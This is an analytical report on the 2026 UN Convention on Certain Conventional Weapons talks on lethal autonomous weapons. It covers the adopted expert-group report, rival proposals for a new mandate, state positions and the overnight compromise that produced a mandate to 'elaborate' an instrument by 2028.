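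The Washington Post later reported on the closed-door talks, citing documents it had reviewed and three people familiar with the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of the article, says US and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the text on the final day. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had been asked to leave. The US and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

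### What the adopted report left out

The Post reported that the two countries had removed the requirement for predictable and reliable operation, the reference to ethical considerations, and a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Delegates' comments on the adopted report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, at the preparatory meeting a week later support the first two claims. Brazil, Norway, Ireland and Cuba regretted the loss of predictability and reliability, and Ireland, Cuba and Panama regretted the loss of the reference to ethics.

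The third, a requirement to review targets, is harder to match with the drafts. No delegation at the preparatory meeting mentioned its deletion, and the December version contained no such requirement. A general duty to check each target before an attack would have come close to banning the weapons that the text sets out to regulate, since they select and engage targets without human intervention. The Post may have been describing the provision on human assessment of legal obligations, which mentioned the effects of the targeting functions, or a version of that provision from the final week.

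Delegates also named several losses beyond the Post's three. The table compares the December 2025 version with delegates' accounts of the adopted report.

| Subject | Version of 18 December 2025 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable effects | Prohibits use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | No such prohibition |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain if the weapon cannot be used lawfully | Removed by the chair on 3 September |
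| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with five measures | "Control and human judgement", with some measures |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change without human intervention | Left for future work |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard within the chain of command | Removed |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation | Not mentioned; added by June 2026 | Removed |
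| Legal review | For new weapons and significant modifications | Kept, but not for modifications |
| Bias | Prevent and mitigate as far as possible | Kept in some form; Mexico wanted firmer wording |
| Accountability | Stays with people; states investigate incidents | Principle and some measures kept; practical details left for later |

The most important deletion was the prohibition on unpredictable effects. Brazil argued that it followed from existing humanitarian law, and the ICRC had described it as an application of the ban on indiscriminate attacks. If they are right, the rule still binds commanders, but the report no longer explains how it applies to autonomous weapons. If the objectors are right that the wording went beyond existing law, the prohibition would have been one of the few new rules in the text. Either way, the adopted version gives less guidance than the draft to someone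 deciding whether to launch a weapon.

The limit on changes to the mission seems to have been cut very late. Turkey's statement on Friday afternoon still refers to a provision on mission parameters. A week later, Norway listed human authorisation of such changes among the measures that had not "reach[ed] sufficient maturity in time". France and the United States also named subjects that needed more work, including the review of modified weapons. It is partly fair to call these gaps unfinished work, because states did disagree about the terms. But Austria said that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute to a text that the group had spent three years developing.

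Changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" detached the word "human" from "control", which Human Rights Watch had asked delegates not to do. Austria had complained of a similar loss in 2023. Italy noted that the report lets people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Indirect judgement and control could include a decision a commander made hours before the attack, or perhaps one engineers made when they designed the weapon.

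IANS also reports, citing Human Rights Watch, that the final text dropped references to design and development and narrowed the legal framework from international law in general to humanitarian law. Several delegations instead quoted the report's standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be slightly broader. Both wordings are narrower than the draft, which referred to international law and named humanitarian law as one part of it. Human Rights Watch had valued the draft wording because it allowed for human rights law, which matters if police forces acquire such weapons.

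### A broader characterisation

The characterisation was kept and in some respects expanded. According to legal scholar Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the adopted version describes weapons and components "operating together". The combination must be capable of carrying out all three targeting functions, without its operator intervening, "in a way that results in loss of life".

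The chair said that "operating together" meant the same as the earlier "functionally integrated", but Sari doubts this. Functional integration implied that a component was part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without the data. In a modern network, a sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third system may attack it, and each can change roles during the battle. Under the new wording, all of these might be part of an autonomous weapon because they can contribute to an attack. States' legal reviews might then have to cover equipment that is not itself a weapon, and Sari is not sure that states intended this.

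The understanding that the chair read out on Friday, recorded in a United Nations transcript, also emphasises what a weapon can do. The group had considered and rejected proposals to judge a weapon by its intended purpose or primary function. A weapon that operators normally control by hand would therefore seem to qualify if it also has a fully autonomous mode. The reference to loss of life does not exclude the use of such a weapon against empty vehicles, because the test is what the weapon can do.

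The adopted text seems to exclude attacks on a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen themselves. The chair gave the example of a particular formation that military personnel have identified. If they specify only a class of targets, such as tanks, and let the system decide which tanks to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon. Colombia and Ireland emphasized this statement when they welcomed the report, presumably because a government could otherwise stretch "specific group" to cover every enemy vehicle in a region.

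### Breakthrough or lowest common denominator

The chair called the outcome "a monumental result". He said no delegation had got what it wanted, but 128 countries with very different armies and legal obligations now had a common text. The Dutch government also saw a significant breakthrough that could lead to global rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Germany's delegation would have liked additional provisions, but a few days later it considered the text excellent, given how many ways the talks could have failed.

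There is a good case for this view. The group had never before agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. The United States, which had long seen a characterisation as elusive, named it and the explanation of control and human judgement as two particular advances. France and Spain said the report also kept the two-tier approach, although Cuba disagreed. With an agreed definition and structure, negotiators will at least start with a shared understanding of which weapons they are discussing.

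Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not alter existing ones. It read the word "must" in the report as referring only to duties that each state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not want its agreement to count as evidence that the protocol's rules bind everyone as customary law. It added that references to control and human judgement set no new standard and do not require constant, direct human control. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

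Turkey was right about the report's legal status, although one country's statement cannot change what the others agreed to. The mandate had never authorised a treaty, and even Panama, which wanted one, described the elements as non-binding. The report was also cautious in its recommendations, which were that the Review Conference endorse the elements without prejudice to future discussions or to the nature of any instrument.

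Human Rights Watch and the ICRC both criticised the outcome but did not reject it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report does not fully reflect the progress made over three years, yet still provides "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". The ICRC criticised the report for recalling general rules instead of turning them into operational guidance, and called this "a missed opportunity" but "far from a dead end".

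This position is consistent, because a basis for negotiations does not have to contain everything that a treaty should, though it may also look convenient for organisations that wanted negotiations whatever the text said. Ireland argued that most states parties still considered the deleted parts of the June text relevant, and governments can propose them again. Those proposals would start at a disadvantage, however, because the United States and Russia could now point to a text that all 128 states had accepted without the deleted parts.

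## September to mid-November 2026: rival proposals for the next mandate

The expert group's mandate ended when it adopted its report. The group recommended that the Review Conference "decide by consensus" on future work but did not suggest what that work should be. Unless states agreed on a new mandate in November, the CCW would have no body working on autonomous weapons. Governments spent the next ten weeks arguing over whether the group should start negotiating, how long it should have, and whether it should aim for a treaty.

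### The September preparatory meeting

Delegates met for three days in the week after the group finished. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore brought a working paper on possible next steps. According to a United Nations transcript, Belgium's delegate stressed that the four countries were not recommending any of them. The paper covered only options within the CCW, including renewing the existing mandate and using Article 8, the convention's provision for calling a conference on a new protocol.

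Many delegations ruled out a renewal. Brazil called it unacceptable, and Ireland said it would "run counter to the needs of the moment". Austria argued that more deliberation would not resolve any of the issues left open in the group's final week. According to the UN transcript, the delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) listed a dozen synonyms for "finished" before calling the old mandate an ex-mandate. Panama suggested that if states did adopt a similar mandate, they should at least cut the meetings to five days.

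Supporters of negotiations were less united on the result they wanted. Austria, Cuba, Ireland and Panama asked for a new protocol. Brazil also wanted a protocol, but its minimum demand was a mandate to negotiate an instrument. Norway thought a binding instrument should be one aim of the talks, alongside practical guidelines, and Switzerland was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. This flexibility could have made talks easier to start, but it also showed opponents that some treaty supporters might settle for less.

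Most of these countries also wanted to keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa, which supported a negotiating mandate, warned that moving them elsewhere could deepen divisions. The State of Palestine went further and wanted a special conference under Article 8 if the Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations.

### From a one-year deadline to five more years

In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The expert group would meet for twenty-five days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft to that year's annual meeting, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), an article in a newsletter sympathetic to a treaty. Negotiators were to build on the elements agreed in September, and the proposal did not list any prohibitions. The schedule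 was ambitious, since the group had needed thirty days over three years to write those elements.

Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the conference's committee on new protocols, published his own draft mandate on 23 October. It kept the goal of a protocol but gave negotiators until 2028, with fifteen days of meetings a year (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Peru had said in September that it wanted a mandate bold enough for real progress and balanced enough for broad support. Schialer's draft met treaty supporters' main demand but gave opponents little except an extra year. He and the conference's Swiss president-designate, Julien Thöni, began closed consultations with diplomats in Geneva on 28 October.

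The Stop Killer Robots campaign wanted a tighter deadline, with negotiations lasting one year, and described a mandate for anything less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". Belgium warned that if states failed to adopt a treaty mandate, confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with modern threats would fall sharply.

The United States set out its alternative in a working paper dated 4 November. The paper proposed that the expert group work for five more years on a non-binding instrument, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). That would have taken the process to about the next Review Conference. The US delegation had already told the September meeting that the group would need several years, more sessions each year and subgroups on particular legal or technical questions. Russia was willing to renew the group's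 work but wanted it to remain "a forum for discussions".

France, Germany and Britain took positions between these two sides. France said that the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", but it was ready to consider other mandates if consensus required it. Germany looked forward to work on "a meaningful instrument". Neither specified the instrument's legal form. Both had joined Brazil's call for negotiations in September 2025, along with twelve other NATO members, but Britain had not, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, a commentary by the British advocacy group Article 36. In September 2026 Britain asked for a new mandate that built on the group's results and could "command broad support", wording that would allow negotiations but not require them.

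| Proposed by | Outcome sought | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | Annual meeting in 2027 | 25, over three sessions |
| Ambassador Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 30, half in each year |
| France, Germany and Britain | Further work towards an instrument, with its legal form left open; France was willing to negotiate | None stated in September | None stated in September |
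| United States | Non-binding instrument | Five more years | More sessions each year; no number given in September |
| Russia | Continued discussion, without new restrictions | None stated in September | None stated in September |

The seven states and Schialer differed mainly over the timetable, so they could have compromised fairly easily. Schialer and the United States were much further apart, because a longer deadline would not settle whether the result should be a treaty. Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the conference's final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

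### The First Committee vote

On 29 October, during the consultations in Geneva, the General Assembly's First Committee passed a new resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Løvold reported that the resolution urged the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems".

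This was a stronger request than the previous year's. In 2025 the UN General Assembly had asked CCW members to work towards completing the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". That resolution passed the First Committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2023 resolution, which asked only for governments' views and a report, had received 164 votes. Support had fallen only slightly as the requests moved from studying the issue to negotiating.

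The resolution's word "instrument" leaves the legal form open, so a government that wanted only guidelines could vote in favour. Edwards cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. By that count, at least 33 of the resolution's 163 supporters had not committed themselves to a treaty. The five votes against are also hard to read as votes on a treaty alone. The United States was proposing its own instrument a week later, so it may have objected mainly to the call for negotiations.

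The vote also had no direct effect on the CCW. The General Assembly can call on the convention's members to act but cannot give the expert group a mandate, and many of the countries that vote in New York do not belong to the CCW. All five opponents except North Korea are members, and any of those four could block a decision in Geneva despite having lost the New York vote by a very large margin.

Campaigners also pointed to opinion polls. Løvold cites an October survey by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants limits on autonomous weapons, in which 94 per cent of respondents in Britain favoured a treaty on AI weapons. The result suggests broad sympathy for limits, but it is little evidence of which weapons people would give up if rival armies kept them.

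### Whether existing law is enough

The opponents' most basic argument is that a treaty would be redundant. Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". The United States also considers a new treaty unnecessary. The argument has some force, since a commander who sends a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians into a crowded town breaks existing law.

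Cuba agreed that humanitarian law applies in full but said this does not ensure meaningful human control. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" if states did not clarify the law together. Russia, for example, accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance but wants each state to choose the form of that control. Two armies could then use the same weapon in similar towns, one with an operator ready to abort the attack and the other with nobody watching, and both could claim that a human was in control.

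Cuba and Austria therefore have a good case for more specific rules. Those rules would not necessarily have to be binding, since detailed guidelines could also explain what human control involves.

In its November paper, the United States added that nobody had established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, the CCW's traditional grounds for restricting a weapon. This is a strong objection to the ban on all autonomous weapons that Cuba wants, but a weaker one to the two-tier approach, which would prohibit only some of them. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A government that rejects those bans needs a more specific reason than the general claim that autonomous weapons can be used lawfully.

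### Precision and military advantage

The United States also argues that autonomy can protect civilians. Its November paper says states' experience shows that appropriate autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians" compared with weapons that lack them, and that hampering responsible innovation would defeat the CCW's humanitarian purpose. Its 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, made a similar case about how such technology might limit civilian casualties. Russia, too, said in September that the weapons could significantly reduce harm.

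Human Rights Watch replied in a 2025 report that autonomous weapons could misidentify targets, discriminate against vulnerable groups and leave nobody accountable when an attack goes wrong. Both sides may be right about different weapons. A munition that homes in on a military radar follows a distinctive signal and may do less damage than an artillery barrage against the same site. A weapon that looks for fighters in a town has to interpret people's clothing, behaviour and possessions, which can easily mislead it. Precision is therefore a good reason to keep some autonomous weapons legal, but it does not rule out a treaty banning others.

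Opponents also fear that a treaty would penalise the countries that obey it. Breaking Defense (2023) summarised the US concern as the loss of legitimate and even life-saving uses of a technology that was still developing quickly. In September, Singapore called a binding instrument the "gold standard" for many countries, but said that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out.

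The CCW's rules partly reduce the worry about unequal obligations, because they imply that parties to a protocol would not have to observe it against an enemy that had rejected it. But a ban on manufacture would still prevent those parties from having the weapons ready.

Singapore's objection is harder to answer, because a treaty without the main producers would not cover most of the weapons. Supporters reply that waiting will make those countries even less willing to accept limits. The ICRC (2026) cites the early ban on blinding lasers as a precedent and argues that risks from autonomous weapons will be "far harder to contain" once armies deploy them widely. The precedent favours early action, but autonomous weapons are much more useful to armies than blinding lasers were, and by autumn 2026 reports from Ukraine had already linked the use of autonomous weapons to civilian deaths.

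The older objection that governments do not agree on what they are discussing had weakened. In 2023 a State Department spokesman said it was not the right time to negotiate a treaty because states still had basic disagreements. By September 2026 they had agreed on a characterisation of autonomous weapons, which the United States praised. The US delegation now listed narrower questions, such as how existing rules apply in practice and when states should review a modified weapon. Norway replied that such issues "can and should be resolved in the negotiations on the instrument itself". Treaty talks usually work this way, but they are more likely to fail when they start without agreement on central provisions.

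### Voluntary or binding rules

The United States preferred a non-binding text, arguing that governments could adopt it quickly and update it as technology and military practice changed. It also said a treaty would create separate legal regimes for countries that ratified it and countries that did not.

The history of the CCW partly supports both points. States amended the protocol on mines in 1996, but Cuba told the September meeting that it remains committed to the original version. Thirty years later, the convention's members still do not all follow the same rules on mines. However, separate regimes are normal in the CCW, and they have not stopped the United States from joining all five protocols.

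The US timetable also weakens the argument that voluntary rules would be faster. The United States wanted five years to develop them, whereas Schialer proposed two years for a draft protocol. The protocol would then need formal adoption and twenty ratifications, so it might not take effect much earlier than the American text. But voluntary rules would lose much of their advantage if writing them took as long as bringing a treaty into force.

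New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would create common obligations, strengthen compliance and last longer. A treaty would not guarantee compliance, but a government could not disown it as easily as Russia had disowned the UN's voluntary guidelines on ammunition.

Norway and Switzerland suggested combining a protocol with guidelines. States could put basic prohibitions in the protocol and technical advice in the guidelines, which would be easier to revise. This would address the US concern about updating the rules, but not the objection to any new legal obligations.

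### Where five military powers stood

Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that only about a dozen countries opposed a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia. These three were among the five countries that voted against the October resolution, though their aims differed somewhat. India and China did not vote against it, and their positions in Geneva differed from those of the other three.

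Russia opposed new rules most firmly. It accused some governments and campaigners of using humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify restrictions on weapons. But it welcomed the expert group's report and said it would help to draw up a new mandate. It also insisted that the CCW was the best place to discuss the subject and that talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. Since decisions in the CCW require Russia's consent, keeping the talks there and limiting them to discussion would protect it from unwanted rules.

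The United States wanted more from the process than Russia did. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it described the group's task as oriented towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument". In September 2026 it proposed that governments voluntarily share information on how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, to inform the text and build confidence. It firmly objected to making the result binding. It had voted for the General Assembly's first resolution in 2023 but voted against the 2026 text, which shows how far it would go to resist a call for negotiations.

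Israel briefly explained its position, congratulating the expert group but stressing that the report did not prejudge the nature of any recommendations. It was ready to continue "the constructive discussion" under a new mandate, but did not mention negotiations. It valued the CCW for balancing military and humanitarian considerations, and said governments should work together to address terrorist groups' abuse of international law. Israel had abstained in 2023, so it too had moved towards open opposition in New York.

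India wanted the group to continue deliberating, with enough time to keep up with the technology. It suggested that governments use the meetings to compare how they were applying the guiding principles and the new elements at home. It welcomed the two-tier approach but did not want states to stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research, and it asked negotiators to recognise that countries face "differing security realities". India also opposed parallel sets of rules. It had been among the opponents in 2023 but was not among those of the 2026 resolution, perhaps partly because the new text directed the work to the CCW.

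China told the September meeting that it favoured new rules for emerging technologies and supported developing them continuously within the CCW. It hoped that the Review Conference would agree on a "mutually acceptable" mandate, but did not say whether the next text should be binding. In earlier years it had supported a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them, which would have let it continue building them. China's position was compatible with both Schialer's draft and a weaker mandate, so it could wait for the United States and Russia to object.

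## 16 to 21 November 2026: how the compromise was reached

The Review Conference was due to run from Monday 16 to Friday 20 November, but it ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday. A dispute over who could speak delayed the opening. Delegates then negotiated the mandate in closed meetings, and on the final night treaty supporters gave up most of what they had asked for.

### The dispute over observers

The dispute had started a few days earlier, when the parties to the protocols on unexploded munitions and on mines held their annual conferences on 12 and 13 November. Both meetings ended without adopting even an agenda, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Russia would agree to the agenda and the rules of procedure only if the meetings limited when observers could speak.

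Russia wanted all observers, including campaign groups, to speak in a single segment at the end of the day, in "a non-politicised manner". If any state party alleged a breach, the whole segment would have to stop. Russia's complaint, however, was about the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. A Russian delegate accused the EU of abusing its status "to politicise the discussion".

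Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, called these conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other EU members argued that letting one delegation end the segment would interfere with the powers of the conference president. Britain said a slot at the end of the day implied that observers had nothing to add. The United States also objected, disagreeing with Russia on procedure although both countries opposed a treaty.

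Russia could reasonably dislike an observer attacking a state party in a forum on weapons law, but its conditions would have done little to stop the criticism. All 27 EU members belong to the CCW, and any of them could have made the same accusations in its own name. Campaign groups had more to lose, because they cannot speak after the observers' segment ends.

The understanding about non-governmental organisations that allowed the September meeting to start had not resolved the question of the EU, and diplomats failed to settle it over the weekend. Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda at the opening session on Monday, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

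From Tuesday, delegates discussed autonomous weapons in informal rounds closed to the public, as the Swiss weekly WOZ reported in *Killerroboter* (2026). This let them start work without first settling the quarrel, but it also kept outsiders from watching governments defend their objections. For much of September, by contrast, the UN's broadcasts and transcripts had shown who said what.

The dispute also left little time for the conference's other task, reviewing the whole convention and its five protocols. Russia's objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to a Reuters report, Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). States had already missed other chances to discuss these subjects. The 2025 annual meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and the stalled conferences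 on mines and unexploded munitions had just ended without doing their work.

### The count of 98 states

Pakistan said on Tuesday that the conference faced "one defining decision" on which the convention's credibility depended. Løvold reports that Ambassador Schialer's proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028 won clear majority support early in the week, and that about a dozen states backed the more ambitious deadline of one year.

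Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published its own count, titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist, in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument". If that description is right, the coalition's title overstates the states' support.

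The coalition got the number by monitoring governments' positions itself, probably through public statements, as in the earlier counts by Automated Decision Research. Anyone using that method has to decide whether a vague statement counts as openness.

The figure of 98 is not directly comparable with the campaign's earlier totals, which measured different things. The 130 supporters of a binding instrument came from the whole world, while the 98 are probably all members of the CCW, which would make them about three-quarters of its 128 states. The 66 members counted in August had endorsed talks based on a particular draft, so the rise to 98 does not show that 32 governments changed their minds within three months.

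Reuters wrote, without giving a source, that "around 100 countries" wanted legally binding rules within a short timeframe. The number is probably the coalition's 98, rounded up. But the description is too strong if some of the 98 were merely open to negotiating and only a dozen or so had backed the one-year deadline. AFP wrote only that a majority of states had favoured a binding agreement when they arrived. This is the safest version, and no other account contradicts it.

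### A compromise on the first evening

A Swiss official had sketched something close to the eventual outcome before the closed talks began. WOZ reports that at a reception in the UN building on Monday evening, Reto Wollenmann, the Swiss foreign ministry's senior adviser on AI and international security, showed a Peruvian colleague a paragraph he had just written on his phone. It proposed that states open the way to negotiations now and decide later whether the agreement should be legally or only politically binding. The Peruvian nodded, and Wollenmann went to try the idea on the American and Russian representatives.

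A nod at a reception is not a commitment, but the scene suggests that the option of leaving the legal form open was available from the first day, rather than invented by exhausted delegates in the last hours. Treaty supporters spent the week trying to get something better. If word of the paragraph spread, that may have made their task harder, since opponents of a treaty had less reason to accept a protocol once they knew that a mediator was already offering an alternative.

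### From Thursday's brackets to Friday's "framework protocol"

Most of what is known about the closed talks comes from Magnus Løvold, who writes the newsletter *Spoiler Alert* for Lex International, a group that advocates stronger international law. The group's founder, Beatrice Fihn, criticised the outcome as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold favours a treaty and concluded that states serious about one should now pursue it elsewhere. He quotes wording that appeared on the screen in the meeting room, but he does not name his sources, and he presents Russia's objections as reported rather than confirmed. The news agencies and the conference president support his account of the outcome but do not describe the intermediate versions of the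 text. The table sets out the sequence he gives.

| Time | Task for the expert group | Result | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate | A protocol | Yes |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | In dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" | Yes |
| Friday night | Presumably negotiate | A protocol | Yes |
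| Later that night | Presumably negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol | At least in part |
| Later still | Presumably negotiate | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | In part |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Left open |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument | Left open |

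By Thursday evening all the operative parts of Schialer's draft were in square brackets. "Consider and formulate", the proposed alternative to "negotiate", came from the 2023 mandate, so the expert group's task would have stayed much the same. Replacing "protocol" with "instrument or instruments" would have allowed a non-binding text, or several separate ones.

Delegates also argued about the purpose of the new text. They produced a heavily qualified sentence saying it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This suited governments such as Russia that considered existing law sufficient. Jurist reports that during the conference Russia cited a 2024 paper in which it had asked the expert group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Løvold blames the United States and Russia for gradually weakening the draft, but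 he does not say which delegation asked for which words. The sentence was still in brackets, which mark disputed wording, so treaty supporters had not yet conceded anything.

The version that appeared on Friday afternoon was better for them in one respect, because it brought back negotiations and a protocol, although now a "framework protocol". In return, it kept most of the limits on content. The protocol would "specify" and "codify" humanitarian law and set out measures to help states carry it out, with further rules only "where appropriate". Løvold does not name the country that proposed it and writes that nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was. Since the CCW is already a framework treaty, a framework protocol might have needed protocols of its own.

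Changing the content was unlikely to satisfy Russia. Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Other delegates suspected that this was partly a tactic, since a diplomat who claims to be unable to compromise puts pressure on everyone else to do so. They could not easily test the claim, but it is at least plausible, because Russia had said since September that it wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. A few minutes after four that afternoon, Euronews published *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026).

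### The last night

Løvold describes the next three versions as concessions by the treaty majority, which hoped to win the support of Russia and the United States, but this description fits some versions better than others. Dropping the word "framework" left an ordinary protocol, which the majority had wanted from the start.

The majority made its first major concession when delegates replaced the protocol with an instrument that would have both binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol". Anyone who wanted a purely voluntary text would still have had to argue against that presumption. Delegates then dropped the presumption, leaving an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", which would still have made some of the rules law. Norway and Switzerland had been open to such a combination in September, so the majority had not yet gone beyond what some of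 its own members could accept.

The text presented at about 2:00 dropped that promise. States would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but the reported wording did not settle whether the instrument would be binding. This was a large concession, but treaty supporters still had two things they valued. The word "negotiate" would have moved the expert group beyond preparatory work for the first time, and "prohibitions and restrictions" echoed the CCW's full title and pointed to the two-tier approach. The text also met Brazil's minimum demand from September.

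Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. The word "elaborate" was already in the 2021 mandate, which had asked the group to elaborate "possible measures".

The change of verb is the best-documented step of the night. The New Indian Express reported that Thöni told AFP afterwards that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and that states had settled on "elaborate" instead. Diplomats also told Reuters that negotiators had spent hours overnight on a handful of words, which fits Løvold's timings. Løvold is the only source for the removal of "prohibitions and restrictions". Thöni does not seem to have thought that the removal ruled out prohibitions, because he said the coming work should establish which weapons international humanitarian law can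 forbid and which it can regulate.

### Who weakened the text

Accounts differ somewhat on who was responsible for the weaker outcome. Reuters attributed it to Russia's opposition, although it listed the United States and Israel among the countries that had resisted binding rules. The Associated Press wrote that advocacy groups complained of obstruction "largely by Russia". Jurist blamed the failure to agree on treaty negotiations on the opposition of major military powers, including Russia and the United States. Løvold's headline also named both countries, but the only objections he described from the final hours were Russia's.

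These accounts are compatible if the two countries blocked different things. The United States had come to Geneva with a proposal for a non-binding instrument, so it had an obvious reason to resist a protocol. It had a less obvious reason to oppose the 2:00 text, which no longer required binding rules. But it had voted in October against a resolution calling for negotiations, so it may have welcomed or even shared Russia's objection. The evidence that Russia was responsible for the last change is much stronger than the evidence that the United States was.

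The United States and Russia kept their veto over any later step towards binding rules, but Løvold's conclusion that they "got what they had sought" overlooks what they gave up. The United States had asked for five more years and an explicitly non-binding text, but accepted two years and left open whether the text would be binding. Russia had wanted discussion to continue, but accepted an instrument as the goal of the work. Treaty supporters did not get the protocol, but they kept the 2028 deadline from Schialer's draft.

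### Adoption

The talks ended after 4:00, and Thöni announced to reporters that delegates had approved the draft final document, including the new mandate. Reuters reported the cancellation of only some formal meetings, so Russia had presumably allowed the conference to sit formally at least long enough to take this decision.

No treaty supporter blocked the document, though any of them could have done so as easily as Russia could, and Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol. If the talks had broken down, the expert group would have lost its mandate, which would have troubled governments that wanted new rules much more than those content with existing law.

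Some delegations also wanted to protect the forum. Wollenmann had told WOZ that the CCW needed a result that week to remain credible. He valued it as one of the last processes on humanitarian law in which the United States, China and Russia still worked together. His ministry later defended the compromise by saying that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing "but could have been much worse".

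## What the agreement says and what it obliges states to do

The expert group's new mandate is part of the Review Conference's final document. Delegates adopted the draft, CCW/CONF.VII/CRP.1/Rev.1, with some oral changes. The UN will issue the adopted version as CCW/CONF.VII/11, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 that describes the adopted text in detail. The article paraphrases the mandate in Japanese, so it is a better guide to what the clauses require than to their exact English wording. It also dates the decision to 20 November, the last scheduled day of the conference, although delegates did not finish until the next morning.

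The agreement does not ban any weapon or change states' existing duties. Governments did not agree to a pause, so they may continue to develop, buy and export autonomous weapons while the expert group works, and armies may still use any that they could lawfully use before the conference. Governments agreed only to hold meetings, pay for them and consider the result in 2028. These commitments are political, so a government would not break the law by failing to send a delegation to Geneva.

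### The mandate clause by clause

The central words, as Løvold quotes them, are "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", where "elaborate" means to work out in detail. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), by the Lausanne law professor Andreas Ziegler, quotes a Swiss foreign ministry press release that describes the task as beginning to draft an instrument. Delegates in the expert group will probably do much of what negotiators do, such as proposing wording, putting brackets around what they dislike and trading one provision for another. But a delegation that has agreed only to elaborate a text can more easily claim that it never undertook to reach a deal.

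The verb "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. A convention is by definition a treaty, however, while an instrument may not be. States also used the word "instrument" in the 2002 mandate that led to Protocol V, which is a treaty, but they told that group to "negotiate". The 2026 wording therefore allows for a protocol but does not commit states to one, and states added that the group should not prejudge the instrument's nature.

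The group must work and adopt its report by consensus, so a single delegation can keep a sentence out of the instrument or prevent the group from delivering any instrument. In principle, supporters of a treaty can also block a recommendation for purely voluntary guidelines, though they had the same power in November and chose not to use it.

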